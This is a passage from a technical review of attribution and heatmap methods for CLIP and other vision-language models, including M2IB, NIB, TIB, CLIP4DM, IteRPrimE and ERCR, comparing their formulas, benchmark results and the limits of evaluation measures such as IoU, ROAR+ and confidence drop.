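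ROAR+ is less exposed to the problem because it measures what a retrained model learns and evaluates that model on intact pairs. It isn't fully independent either, because Wang and colleagues used it to choose β, σ and the layer for the mask, on pairs kept separate from the test set. They tried 27 combinations, and the scores for web images ranged from 5.63 to 12.72. Nine scored below 7.66, the test result of the next best method, so M2IB's lead on web images depends on good settings. This comparison is rough because the samples differ. They did not use IoU for tuning, and its boxes come from outside the model, but it measures plausibility.

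Which value of β looks better can depend on the measure. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, tested M2IB with β from 0.01 to 0.9. On web images, confidence drop was 0.87 at 0.01, 1.12 at 0.1 and 2.97 at 0.9. Lower is better on this measure, so it favours 0.01 over 0.1. ROAR+, where higher is better, favoured 0.1 in the search by Wang and colleagues. With the best layer and noise scale, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered ROAR+ from 12.72 to 8.88.

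One reason is that a smaller β keeps more of the image. The confidence tests multiply the image by its heatmap, so a heatmap equal to 1 everywhere would leave the image unchanged and give a perfect confidence drop of 0. Its confidence increase would also be 0%, which is why the two measures should be read together.

M2IB did much worse on the tests Zhao and colleagues used for Grad-ECLIP. On ImageNet, its insertion score minus its deletion score was −0.028, against 0.137 for Grad-ECLIP, and it hit the object in 26.4% of pointing-game trials, against 89.0%. For captions, its insertion score was 0.005, the lowest of the methods compared, slightly below raw attention at 0.007. These tests use classification and retrieval performance, so they depend on whether CLIP still scores the right match above the wrong ones, while M2IB's objective includes no wrong matches. Zhao and colleagues also used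 a different version of CLIP, with smaller patches, and M2IB's sensitivity to its settings may account for part of the gap.

Research on other explanation methods shows that a high score does not guarantee a good explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes simple algorithms that wrap an existing text classifier and achieve near-optimal faithfulness scores. The wrapper keeps the classifier's predictions and explanations for the original texts the same, but raises the scores by changing its confidence on the masked texts used in the tests. M2IB does not change the model, so *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) is a closer comparison. It optimises heatmaps directly for the insertion test and finds that the score can stay high after the internal features that supported the output are gone.

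Optimising a measure doesn't always produce a bad explanation, though. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searches for the explanation that scores best on two measures, then evaluates it on four others. It remained competitive on three, but on the fourth a random explanation scored best, which the paper attributes to a flaw in the measure. M2IB's higher ROAR+ scores similarly support it, but this evidence is weaker because ROAR+ was also used to choose its settings.

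### CA-M2IB: letting one side inform the other

In M2IB the target for the image mask is a fixed embedding of the caption. Bourigault, Bourigault and Mandic (2024), in *Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution with Cross-Attention Guidance*, let the target depend on the image as well. Their method, CA-M2IB, uses cross-attention, in which vectors from one input determine how much weight each vector from the other receives:

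Ẽ_text = softmax(Q(Z_image) K(E_text)ᵀ / √d) V(E_text)

Q, K and V are learned transformations, and d is the length of the vectors that Q and K produce. The fit term now compares the noisy image features with Ẽ_text, a version of the caption's embedding that emphasises whatever matches those features. The text side works the same way, with image and text swapped.

This links the two inputs more closely, but still no term compares the image map with the text map. The guidance also requires several vectors to choose among, such as one per word. If E_text were the single vector that CLIP normally produces for a caption, the softmax would have one entry, always equal to 1, and the target would not depend on the image.

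A larger concern is that CA-M2IB adjusts both the attention parameters and the mask to maximise the same objective. The similarity can therefore rise because the target has moved towards the image features, even if the mask has not improved. In the paper's equations, the mask is also applied to features that include the modified embedding. CLIP's image encoder never receives the caption, so the resulting map explains CLIP together with an added attention module.

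CA-M2IB improved on M2IB throughout the tests, which repeat those of Wang and colleagues. IoU on the chest X-rays rose to 25.21%, compared with 23.04% for M2IB in the same experiments. ROAR+ rose from 39.47 to 43.25 for X-rays and from 61.53 to 64.60 for web captions. RISE kept its lead on X-ray texts, with a confidence increase of 58.34% against 39.89%. Bourigault and colleagues saw most of the benefit with specialised vocabulary. For common words, the results ranged from slightly better to slightly worse, and they suggest that plain M2IB may be preferable there. With CLIP, the attention module increases the number of parameters by 2%.

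The IoU gain is the strongest of these results because neither the mask nor the attention module trains on the boxes. The maps match the marked findings better, but this improvement may come from the added module as much as from CLIP.

### NIB: removing the noise and β

Zhu and colleagues object that M2IB's map varies between runs because of random noise and depends strongly on β. They also object that the KL penalty is never negative, so the map can't show that a region counted against the match. In one of their examples, M2IB highlights a cat's face when the text is about a dog.

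Their alternative, the Narrowing Information Bottleneck (NIB), replaces the mask with a single number λ that multiplies every feature in the layer. At λ = 0 the bottleneck is closed, and at λ = 1 it is fully open. NIB follows CLIP's similarity between these two points and divides the total change among the features. The score of patch i is

Aᵢ = Σₖ zᵢₖ ∫₀¹ gᵢₖ(λ) dλ

Here zᵢₖ is the k-th feature of the patch, and gᵢₖ(λ) is the gradient of the similarity with respect to that feature when the whole layer is scaled by λ. Suppose two patches have one feature each. The first patch's feature is 2 and its gradient averaged over λ is 0.04, so its score is 0.08. The second patch's feature is 1 and its average gradient is −0.03, so its score is −0.03. Together they account for a rise in similarity of 0.05. The text map uses the same formula inside the text encoder, with the image embedding fixed. As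 in M2IB, the method never compares or combines the two maps.

The formula is integrated gradients, an established attribution method that adds up gradients along a straight path from a neutral starting point to the input. NIB applies it to a hidden layer, starting from zero.

Little of the information bottleneck remains in the method of Zhu and colleagues, because they let the noise go to zero to make it deterministic. With noise of scale σ, the information that passes through is at most λ²‖z‖² / (2σ²), which shrinks as λ falls. Without noise, dividing λz by λ recovers the original features for any λ above zero, so no information is lost until λ reaches zero. The scores are therefore better understood as shares of a change in similarity than as amounts of information.

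Zhu and colleagues prove that NIB satisfies two axioms from the work on integrated gradients, neither of which concerns agreement between image and text. Sensitivity requires that a feature which changes the output receives a non-zero score. They derive it by showing that the scores add up to the change in similarity between a closed and an open bottleneck. Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. Since NIB starts from a hidden layer, this holds only for the part of the network after that layer, so two networks with identical outputs but different features in the layer could still receive different maps.

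*Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* reports gains of 9% for image interpretability and 58.83% for text interpretability. Both figures match the average gap to M2IB on confidence drop and confidence increase over three datasets, when each gap is divided by the larger of the two methods' scores. The paper describes the text figure as a gain over the leading attribution methods, including M2IB, but the same calculation against RISE gives 34%.

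NIB's gain on images also depends on the β used for M2IB. The comparison uses M2IB results close to those at β = 0.1, but Zhu and colleagues show in an appendix that M2IB at β = 0.01 has a lower confidence drop for images than NIB on all three datasets. Recalculating with that setting turns NIB's 9% gain on images into a loss of about 3% and reduces its gain on text to about 40%. NIB's advantage is therefore much more secure on text than on images, at least on these measures.

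Zhu and colleagues left out ROAR+ because of the computation it requires, and insertion and deletion because their experiments had no task labels. All their tests of map quality use the cosine similarity that NIB divides among the features. Unlike M2IB, NIB doesn't search for a mask that raises this similarity, so the tests favor it less than they favor M2IB. But they still can't show whether NIB's maps would do well on an unrelated measure.

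NIB is also faster than M2IB. The reported 63.95% speed-up is the average reduction in time per pair, so NIB processes 2.4 to 3.1 times as many pairs per second.

NIB removes β, but its results still depend on the mask layer and the number of steps used to approximate the integral. Its confidence drop for ImageNet texts was 0.42 with the mask at layer 9 and 3.50 at layer 5, which is worse than M2IB's 2.60. More steps should give a more accurate value, but going from 5 to 20 raised the text confidence drop on all three datasets, including from 0.21 to 0.47 on web captions. Either the more accurate scores are worse explanations, or confidence drop does not reliably show which explanation is better.

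*TIB* (Huang, Liu and Jiao, 2026) is a later study of captions that don't fit their images. It also compared NIB and M2IB on matching pairs from the RefCOCO dataset, again using boxes around objects. NIB had the better confidence drop for images (0.72 against 0.84) and confidence increase (48.16% against 45.52%), but M2IB had the higher IoU (14.20% against 11.96%).

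## TIB: what happens when the caption does not fit the image

M2IB uses the caption to determine which parts of the image matter, so a wrong caption gives the image mask a wrong target. Huang and colleagues study this problem, which is common in data from the web. They cite a collection of narrated videos in which more than half of the clips do not match their captions. Their method, the Tempered Information Bottleneck (TIB), reduces the caption's influence on the saliency map when the caption does not seem to fit the image.

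### Good and bad captions under one objective

TIB starts from an assumption about the data. Every pair has a hidden alignment state s, which records whether the image and text match and, if not, in what way:

p(s) = φ p_A(s) + (1 − φ) Σⱼ qⱼ p_Mⱼ(s)

Here φ is the share of pairs that match, and p_A is their distribution. Each p_Mⱼ is the distribution of pairs with one kind of mismatch, and qⱼ is that kind's share of all mismatched pairs, so the qⱼ add up to 1. If 70% of pairs match, 20% have captions that leave out something important and 10% have captions that name a wrong object, then φ is 0.7 and the two values of q are 2/3 and 1/3.

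Huang and colleagues use these states to split M2IB's fit term, the information that the noisy features Z carry about the other input's embedding E:

I(Z; E) = φ I_A(Z; E) + (1 − φ) I_M(Z; E) + I(Z; E; s)

The aligned part, I_A, comes from pairs that match, while the contamination part, I_M, comes from regularities among mismatched pairs. If a travel site puts "book now" under every beach photograph, sand predicts the text although the text doesn't describe sand. The last term covers links that arise because Z and E both depend on the hidden state. For example, if blurred photographs tend to have careless captions, blur helps predict the text across the whole dataset even if it doesn't help within the matched or mismatched pairs alone.

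This split is an identity that holds for any way of sorting the pairs, because its proof defines the last term as the total information minus the average information within each state. We therefore can't use it to estimate how large the contamination is. As evidence that the mixture is real, Huang and colleagues fitted bell curves to CLIP's similarity scores for samples from three datasets. For Conceptual Captions and Flickr8k, the best fit had only one or two curves. This is weak evidence, because a lopsided distribution can need two curves even when all the pairs are of one kind.

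The split also describes a whole dataset, whereas Wang and colleagues specify that M2IB fits a separate mask to each image-caption pair. Bad captions elsewhere in the data therefore can't affect the map for a given photograph, but a bad caption for that photograph is enough to cause what Huang and colleagues call a forced explanation.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat. With the caption "a cat", letting the features of the cat's face through the mask raises CLIP's similarity score from 0.20 to 0.30. With "a dog", it raises the score from 0.12 to 0.22, because cats and dogs look somewhat alike. The gain is 0.10 both times, and the compression penalty for those features is also the same, so opening the mask improves M2IB's objective equally in both cases. The objective does not take into account that 0.22 is a poor score. M2IB therefore produces a confident map of the cat's face for both captions,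 even though "a dog" is wrong.

### A variance for each pair

TIB's remedy is a predicted variance σ² for each pair. The model now predicts the caption's embedding with a normal distribution of that variance, so a high σ² means a loose prediction whose errors cost little. Averaged over pairs, TIB minimises

(d/2) ln σ² − ℓ/σ² + β · KL

where d is the length of the embedding, ℓ is the fit between the noisy features and the caption, and KL is M2IB's compression penalty. The logarithm stops the variance from growing without limit.

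Here ℓ must be a similarity, because minimising −ℓ/σ² raises it, even though the symbol usually stands for a loss. The derivation in the paper's appendix confirms this by setting ℓ proportional to −‖E − g(Z)‖², where g(Z) is the embedding that the noisy features produce. Treating ℓ as an error would train the mask to reduce the similarity between image and caption.

Huang and colleagues allow other similarities for ℓ, such as one based on the cosine, but its zero point matters. If ℓ were the plain cosine and positive, the objective would fall without limit as σ² approached zero, and the variance would collapse. Subtracting 1 prevents this because cos − 1 is never positive. If the variance affected nothing else, the best variance would then be 2(1 − cos)/d. Cosines of 0.30 and 0.15 give 1.40/d and 1.70/d, which differ by only 21%, so this part of the objective separates good captions from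 bad ones rather weakly.

Dividing the fit term by the variance σ² without changing the compression penalty has the same effect on the mask as raising β, so a doubtful pair gets a more compressed map. The standard deviation σ also replaces M2IB's fixed noise scale, so the masked features of a doubtful pair get stronger noise.

### The stop-gradient

Dividing by a learned variance can leave a network with a poor fit. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network to fit a sine wave and to predict its own error at each point. The fit was still poor after ten million updates, while training with ordinary squared error gave the best fit in about a hundred thousand. Points that the network fitted badly got a high variance, which reduced their weight in training, so they stayed badly fitted.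 In a dataset of sliding objects, these down-weighted points were the most important ones.

TIB adopts their solution, which multiplies the first two terms of the objective by σ^(2α), with α between 0 and 1. A stop-gradient makes the optimiser treat this factor as a constant, so it can't lower the objective by adjusting the weight instead of improving the fit. For the mask, the result is an effective β of

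β · σ^(2 − 2α)

With α = 0, a pair with four times the variance has four times the effective β. With α = ½, it has twice the effective β. With α = 1, the variance no longer weakens the fit and acts only through the noise. Seitzer and colleagues generally got the best trade-off with α = ½.

Seitzer and colleagues wanted to prevent this effect because it makes a model neglect difficult but valid data. TIB relies on the same effect to discount captions that don't match the image. A correct caption with unusual wording could therefore lose its saliency map for the same reason as a wrong one.

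A small added network predicts the variance σ² from the features of the input being explained, which for an image map is the image alone. If this network were trained once and reused, it would give a photograph the same variance whatever its caption. TIB instead fits the bottleneck anew for each image-caption pair, so the caption influences the variance through the fit term.

Huang and colleagues use five noisy copies of each input, β = 0.1 and ten Adam steps with a learning rate of 0.01, whereas M2IB uses a learning rate of 1. The small learning rate is puzzling because Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. If the mask values start at 0.9933, as in M2IB, ten steps would lower them only to about 0.9926. Either the mask starts at other values, or the maps depend mostly on the size of the features, which for a given image doesn't change with the caption.

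### Results with altered captions

Huang and colleagues ran a controlled test with altered captions from RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that each refer to one object in a photograph. A "selective" caption leaves out one to three elements of the original, and a "perturbed" caption replaces one element with another of the same type. They ran every method with five random seeds and measured the IoU between its image attribution and the object's true region. The baselines included FIxLIP, which scores words and regions in pairs.

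| Caption | TIB | M2IB | FIxLIP | Grad-ECLIP | NIB | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 16.26 | 14.20 | 13.82 | 13.48 | 11.96 | 8.89 |
| Selective | 14.21 | 11.76 | 11.47 | 11.18 | 9.72 | 7.42 |
| Perturbed | 11.83 | 8.73 | 8.55 | 8.26 | 7.08 | 5.36 |

TIB scored highest on all three kinds of caption. Its results also varied less between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, compared with 2 for M2IB. NIB scored lower than M2IB on all three, although it can give negative scores to features that count against a match between image and caption.

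TIB leads M2IB by 2.06 points on aligned captions and by 3.10 points on perturbed ones. Only about one point of the lead on perturbed captions can therefore reflect better handling of mismatch.

All the IoU values are low. Two regions of equal size that share 28% of their area have an IoU of about 16%, so even TIB's maps mostly miss the object or spill well beyond it. This version of CLIP divides a photograph into 49 patches, which limits how closely a map can follow an outline. RefCOCO phrases also often identify an object by its position, and CLIP makes little use of such words. In computer-drawn scenes, Zhao and colleagues added a location word to the name of a shape, and the heatmap did not change.

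The captions are a weaker test than their labels suggest, because some can still fit the image. A selective caption that drops "brown" from "brown dog" is still true. A perturbed caption may swap a word for a synonym, and the published procedure leaves some captions unaltered.

A larger problem is that IoU can't detect suppression, which TIB is supposed to produce. Huang and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 before applying the threshold, so a very faint map scores the same as a vivid one of the same shape. The true region is also the object named in the original phrase, so if someone changes "dog" to "horse", a method gets a high IoU by continuing to highlight the dog. TIB's 11.83 on perturbed captions therefore shows that its maps still highlight the original object more often, but not whether they indicate that the caption is wrong.

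### Does the variance recognise a bad caption?

The risk–coverage test addresses this more directly. Huang and colleagues ranked pairs from lowest to highest predicted variance and plotted the average error of the maps as they kept a growing share of the pairs. With a good ranking, this error stays low until the worst pairs are added. TIB's curve was close to that of an ideal ranking by true error, and clearly below the curves for random order and ranking by caption type. Reversing TIB's order gave much higher errors.

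The variance also identifies pairs that are difficult for other methods. When Huang and colleagues dropped the 20% of RefCOCO pairs with the highest variance, TIB's IoU rose from 16.26 to 18.11 and Grad-CAM's rose from 8.89 to 10.32. Someone could therefore filter pairs by variance and use a different method for the maps.

A filter is only useful if it keeps captions that are correct but hard to match. To test this, Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite captions in two stages. "A busy bus station" became "A public transport hub crowded with commuters" and then an even more roundabout description of travellers moving between buses. The variance for these rewritten captions fell substantially with more optimisation steps and with larger models, whereas the variance for perturbed captions stayed high as the steps increased. This supports the distinction between difficult captions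 and wrong ones, but it also means that a short run is more likely to confuse them.

The ablation changes one component of TIB at a time, and its results are mixed. The figures are percentage-point changes in confidence increase.

| Change to TIB | Aligned | Selective | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted variance | −3.41 | −8.17 | −8.40 |
| Same variance for every pair | −4.19 | −3.79 | −4.05 |
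| No stop-gradient | −0.60 | −1.44 | −1.50 |

Inverting the variance, so that doubtful pairs are treated as reliable and reliable pairs as doubtful, hurts performance more than twice as much on altered captions as on aligned ones. The order of the variances must therefore carry information about mismatch. However, using a fixed variance hurts performance about equally on both kinds of caption, so a good part of the benefit comes from adapting the variance to each pair, whether or not its caption was altered. The stop-gradient makes only a small difference.

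Confidence increase is an odd measure for perturbed captions, because a map scores well by matching a caption that may be false. A method that did not explain false captions would not necessarily score well.

### When CLIP prefers the wrong caption

Suppressing the map makes sense if the map is meant to show where the image supports the caption, but less sense if it is meant to explain CLIP's score, because CLIP often scores wrong captions highly. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) added one false detail to each of a set of short, correct descriptions of photographs, such as turning "log" into "log and zebras". In 509 comparisons on COCO photographs, CLIP scored the correct description higher only 34.0% of the time, against 50% for random choice. When the false detail was a relation between objects, the figure was 27.8%.

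Heatmaps can help explain such errors. Zhao and colleagues compared maps for single words and for phrases in 60 photographs. In a picture without a white horse, the phrase "white horse" produced nearly the same map as "horse", and the word "white" highlighted nothing. CLIP's score for a mismatched phrase of this kind was usually close to its score for the noun alone. The map for "white horse" highlights the horse strongly even though the caption is wrong, but it is still a good explanation. Unlike a blank map, it shows that the score came from the horse and that the missing colour barely lowered it.

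Zhao and colleagues also tested whether their heatmaps help people predict CLIP's behavior. They showed 34 participants photographs with two captions each and asked which caption CLIP would score higher. Accuracy was 67.6% without heatmaps and 80.0% with them. The questions with heatmaps always came after those without, so practice may explain some of the gain.

It is uncertain whether TIB would suppress the map for "white horse", since its variance comes from the fit between CLIP's own embeddings, which is good here. Low variance would leave the map in place with no warning about the caption, while high variance would provide the warning but remove the evidence of what CLIP relied on. Either way, a single number for the whole pair can't show that "white" is the wrong word.

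### CLIP4DM: naming the words that do not fit

Nam, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, look for the wrong word directly. Their method, CLIP4DM, computes a text map in which scores can be negative. If aᵢ is the attention that the end-of-sentence token pays to token i, and S is CLIP's similarity, the token's score is

rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂S/∂aᵢ

A negative score means that slightly more attention to the token would lower the similarity. The earlier method that CLIP4DM builds on sets such scores to zero. It also multiplies the scores of successive layers, which would turn two negatives into a positive, so CLIP4DM averages over the last three layers instead. CLIP4DM then averages the token scores within each word and flags words that score below a small negative threshold. In "A man riding snowboard down a snow covered slope", it flags "snowboard".

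Other work supports this reading of negative scores. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) measures the link between a word and an object in the photograph. The link was positive for 97.1% of pairs in which the word named the object, and negative for 65.6% of pairs in which it named something else. A negative link is therefore a strong sign of mismatch, but about a third of mismatches don't produce one.

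On nocaps-FOIL, a set of 5,000 captions, half of which contain a wrong object, CLIP4DM picked out the wrong word 71.6% of the time. ALOHa, an earlier method that uses reference captions and an object detector, scored 45.2% and was 44 times slower. A simpler method, which removes each word in turn and chooses the one whose removal raises the similarity most, scored 56.6% in Nam and colleagues' results, although their text describes it as more accurate than CLIP4DM.

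Real errors are harder to find than planted ones. On 400 AI-written captions with errors marked by people, the method's accuracy was 34.8%, or 19.3% with the smaller CLIP version that TIB uses. These tests also require the method to name a word. In a test on prompts for AI-generated images, it could flag any number of words or none. Of the words it flagged, 48.7% were actual errors, and it found 23.1% of all the wrong words. It found a third of the wrong nouns but only 13% of the wrong prepositions and similar words, so it would probably miss many of the false relations that Kargi and colleagues added.

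CLIP4DM is most useful when CLIP's score is misleading. Nam and colleagues found captions that scored highly because they contained a distinctive correct word, such as "zebra" or "superman", despite an obvious mistake elsewhere, such as "cookie" in place of "child". Their new score, F-CLIPScore, combines the negative word scores with CLIP's similarity. On a benchmark of deliberately altered captions, F-CLIPScore ranked the correct caption above one with an added false object 88.9% of the time, compared with 78.3% for CLIP's similarity alone. It did slightly worse than CLIP on captions with replaced or swapped words.

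CLIP4DM often flags correct words for small objects and backgrounds, such as "glasses" or "sky", which CLIP tends to overlook. These flags may accurately explain CLIP's output, since the words may have lowered the score, but they make the method unreliable for correcting captions.

CLIP4DM also fails when CLIP's similarity is extremely low. The negative gradient then spreads over many words, few of them cross the threshold, and the method can miss an obvious error in the caption. In such cases the low similarity is already a sign of a mismatch, and a variance like TIB's, which rises as the fit gets worse, should be one too.

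## IteRPrimE and ERCR: refining the image heatmap while the text stays fixed

CLIP4DM looks for errors in the caption, while other methods treat the text as correct and change only the image heatmap until it covers the object that a word or phrase names. This is agreement in the third sense, measured against a human-drawn outline.

*IteRPrimE* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind M2IB) applies the idea to referring image segmentation, in which a program outlines the object in a photograph that matches a phrase such as "left bike on the roadside". The method is zero-shot, meaning it needs no training on this task. Many earlier zero-shot methods cut out every candidate object and use CLIP to find the cut-out that best matches the phrase. A cut-out doesn't show where the object was in the photograph, so these methods often fail on phrases about position. IteRPrimE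 instead computes a heatmap on the whole photograph.

### Giving the main word more weight

The heatmap comes from ALBEF, a model whose text tokens attend directly to image patches through cross-attention and whose output y scores how well image and text match. If Aₖ holds the attention that word k pays to each patch, the word's Grad-CAM map is

Hₖ = Aₖ ⊙ max(0, ∂y/∂Aₖ)

where ⊙ multiplies patch by patch. A patch scores highly if the word attends to it and if more attention would raise the match score.

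Averaging these maps over all words gives each word equal weight. In "a man standing next to a young girl on a grassy hillside", the girl and the hillside pull the heatmap away from the man. IteRPrimE uses a grammar parser to find the main word, which it takes to be the last noun of the first noun phrase. It then adds one extra copy of that word's map to the average for every other content word. With three other content words, the main word's share rises from 1/4 to 4/7. A second adjustment boosts the patches that the main word attends to more than the other words do.

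Repetition accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On one test set of RefCOCOg, which has long phrases, the outlines reached an average IoU of 41.9% when all content words counted equally, 45.7% with repetition alone, 42.3% with the second adjustment alone and 45.8% with both.

These word weights come from a rule of grammar, not the model, so they are not a text map. IteRPrimE would emphasise "bike" even if ALBEF's match score depended mostly on "left".

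### Hiding what the model has already found

Grad-CAM often highlights only a small part of an object. To widen the map, IteRPrimE hides the highlighted patches from the text tokens and computes a new map, which has to draw on other patches. It repeats this, keeping the hidden patches hidden in later rounds. *Emergent Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation from Off-the-shelf Vision-Language Models* (2023) had already used a similar loop, dropping the most salient patches and summing the maps from all rounds.

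IteRPrimE keeps a running average instead:

H′ₜ = λ H′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) σ(Hₜ)

Here Hₜ is the new map, H′ₜ is the running map, which starts at zero, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The paper sets λ to 0.8 but reports 0.2 as the best value in its ablation. After three rounds, the first map contributes 26% of the total weight with λ = 0.8 and only 3% with λ = 0.2. The two values would be consistent if the ablation used λ for the weight of the new map.

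The hiding rule is also incomplete as published. It hides a patch if σ of the patch's score is at least 0.5, which is true of any score of zero or more. A plain Grad-CAM map has no negative scores, so the rule would hide the entire image unless the code first shifts or rescales the map.

After each round, IteRPrimE multiplies the match score by the average of 1 − H′ₜ₋₁ over the image, which measures how much of the image earlier rounds left unhighlighted. It stops when this product falls, or after three rounds. The average is 1 in the first round and lower in the second, so the product falls unless hiding the highlighted patches raises the match score. A higher score is plausible when the first map highlighted the wrong object. When it highlighted the right one, the loop should usually stop early, which may be one reason iteration adds so little in the results below.

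IteRPrimE uses the heatmap to choose its final answer from 200 outlines proposed by a separate network. It discards outlines that miss the heatmap's peak or consist of too many pieces, then picks the one with the highest average heat inside. A wider heatmap can help because, if only the front wheel of a bike is hot, an outline of the wheel has a higher average than an outline of the whole bike.

### Small gains from iteration

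IteRPrimE's average IoU over RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg was 42.9%, against 42.5% for TAS, the best earlier zero-shot method in the comparison. Its lead was larger on PhraseCut, which covers many more kinds of object. On that dataset, using a version of IoU that pools all the images, IteRPrimE scored 38.1% and the next best method scored 29.4%.

The ablation separates the effect of iteration from that of the main word.

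| Version | RefCOCO testA | RefCOCOg test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal word weights, one round | 44.7 | 41.3 |
| Equal word weights, iterated | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| Main word emphasised, one round | 46.1 | 45.1 |
| Main word emphasised, iterated | 46.5 | 45.8 |

Iteration added 0.3 to 0.7 points, while emphasising the main word added 1.4 to 3.9. The score on RefCOCO testA peaked at three rounds and barely changed after that. With the main word emphasised, iteration raised scores on phrases about position by only 0.4 points on RefCOCO testA and 1.0 on RefCOCOg, although Wang, Ni and colleagues describe it as especially helpful for such phrases. Scores on these phrases remained much lower than on others, at 36.5% against 55.0% on RefCOCO testA.

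Newer methods score much higher. *Early Semantic Grounding in Image Editing Models for Zero-Shot Referring Image Segmentation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns the phrase into an instruction to remove the object, gives it to an image-editing model and reads the model's attention without completing the edit. This method reached 60.34% on RefCOCO testA, compared with 46.5% for IteRPrimE.

Their method also refines a heatmap with the text fixed, and here refinement helped a lot. On the RefCOCO validation set, a mask made directly from the attention map had an IoU of 39.44%. Multiplying the map once by a patch-affinity matrix, which spreads heat to similar patches, raised the IoU to 53.36%. Comparing each patch's features with the average features inside and outside the highlighted region then raised it to 57.56%. Multiplying only once also avoids the problem in the dog-and-sofa example,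 where repeated rounds erased the first map.

IoU with a human outline can show that a method found the wrong bike, but not whether the model's match score depended on the bike. IteRPrimE's later rounds make that dependence harder to judge, because they show what the model uses once its first evidence is hidden. This backup evidence is useful when several parts of an image are each enough for a match, but the running average mixes it with the evidence the model used at first.

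### ERCR: one word, several views

A model that writes a caption needs an image map for each word it produces. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, refine such maps with a method called ERCR. They start from the logit lens, a way of reading a model's internal states as words. A language model chooses its next word by multiplying its last internal state by a matrix W, which gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the internal state zᵢ of each image patch:

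aᵢ = the score for the target word in W zᵢ

A high score means that the patch's state points towards the word. It doesn't show that the patch influenced the model's choice, because the method doesn't remove anything or use a gradient.

Liang and colleagues try to correct two faults in these maps. The first comes from the patch grid. By the readout, each patch's state contains information from other parts of the image, but the map assigns the patch's whole score to one cell, which can fragment an object's heatmap. ERCR therefore resizes the image to 50%, 75% and 100% so that the patch boundaries fall in different places. It computes a map for the same word at each size, then rescales the three maps and averages them.

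The average is the map with the smallest total squared distance from the three views. This consistency objective is a version of the second meaning of agreement, using a resized image instead of a reworded caption. It can expose a hot spot that appears at only one size, but averaging does not remove an error common to all three sizes.

### Subtracting the maps of preceding words

The second fault is interference between words. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork, where the map for "fork" also highlights the plate. The paper's method, TAM, corrects each word's map by subtracting a weighted average of the preceding words' maps, with the most weight on words closely related to the current one.

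ERCR reverses that weighting. At each position in a sentence, the model ranks the words that could come next. ERCR measures the overlap rⱼ, from 0 to 1, between the top 50 candidates at an earlier position j and those at the current position. It then makes the earlier word's weight proportional to 1 − rⱼ. The reasoning is that similar candidates suggest shared evidence, which the method should keep, while maps of dissimilar words are more likely to contain leftover context.

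Let A be the averaged map for the current word and C the weighted average of the earlier maps. ERCR finds the multiple of C that best fits A and subtracts it:

β = (A · C) / (C · C)

R = A − βC

It then sets negative values to zero and smooths the result. Suppose a picture has three patches, showing a fork, a plate and a table. If A = (0.8, 0.6, 0.2) and C = (0.2, 0.6, 0.4), then β is 1.07 and R is (0.59, −0.04, −0.23). Setting the negative values to zero leaves only the fork patch.

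If the earlier words produced a map with the same shape as A, the best fit is perfect and the subtraction removes everything, even if A was correct. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the context map may contain useful evidence when a preceding word and the current one share the same part of the image. The weights do little to prevent this loss because they compare candidate words, not image regions. For example, "man" and "shirt" can share a region, but if the model was choosing between "man" and "woman" at one point and between "shirt" and "jacket" at another, the candidates overlap little and the map for "man" gets a high weight.

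For object words with a human-drawn mask, the subtraction removed 82.97% of the heat outside the object. This made the maps more concentrated on the object, but as a side effect the subtraction also removed 57.72% of the heat inside it.

### What F1-IoU rewards

Liang and colleagues use three measures that Li and colleagues introduced for TAM. Obj-IoU compares the map of an object word with the object's mask. For function words such as "is" and "the", which should highlight nothing, Func-IoU measures the share of the image that stays below a threshold set by the nouns in the same caption. A blank map would score 100% on Func-IoU and zero on Obj-IoU, so F1-IoU takes their harmonic mean, which is high only if both scores are high. These are the results for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that writes text about images.

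| Dataset | Measure | TAM | ERCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO Caption | Obj-IoU | 27.37 | 29.35 |
| COCO Caption | Func-IoU | 68.44 | 91.57 |
| COCO Caption | F1-IoU | 39.10 | 44.45 |
| GranDf | Obj-IoU | 18.65 | 23.32 |
| GranDf | Func-IoU | 88.97 | 91.85 |
| GranDf | F1-IoU | 30.83 | 37.20 |

ERCR's gains in F1-IoU over TAM are similar on COCO Caption and GranDf but have different causes. On COCO Caption, more than half of the gain comes from weaker activation for function words. If ERCR had matched TAM on objects and improved only on function words, its F1-IoU would have risen to 42.1. On GranDf, nearly all of the gain comes from better object maps.

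ERCR had the highest F1-IoU for all nine models and all three datasets in the study. Its two parts, averaging over image sizes and subtraction, both contributed. On COCO Caption with Qwen2-VL-2B, F1-IoU was 31.57 with neither part, 36.65 with only the averaging, 41.78 with only the subtraction and 44.45 with both. The full method took 1.93 seconds per image, compared with 1.61 for TAM.

Li and colleagues describe these measures as tests of plausibility, not faithfulness. Func-IoU assumes that the image should not matter for function words, but a model might use the image to choose between "is" and "are". A faithful map for that word would then lower the score.

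### Deletion and insertion with a fixed sentence

Li and colleagues avoided deletion tests because changing the image can make the model write a different sentence, which leaves nothing to compare. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the original sentence and measuring how the log-probability of one word changes as they remove or restore the highest-scoring pixels.

| Qwen2-VL-2B on COCO Caption | TAM | ERCR |
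|---|---|---|
| Drop after deleting the top 10% | 0.942 | 1.205 |
| Drop after deleting the top 30% | 2.182 | 2.403 |
| Gain after inserting the top 10% | 2.000 | 2.209 |
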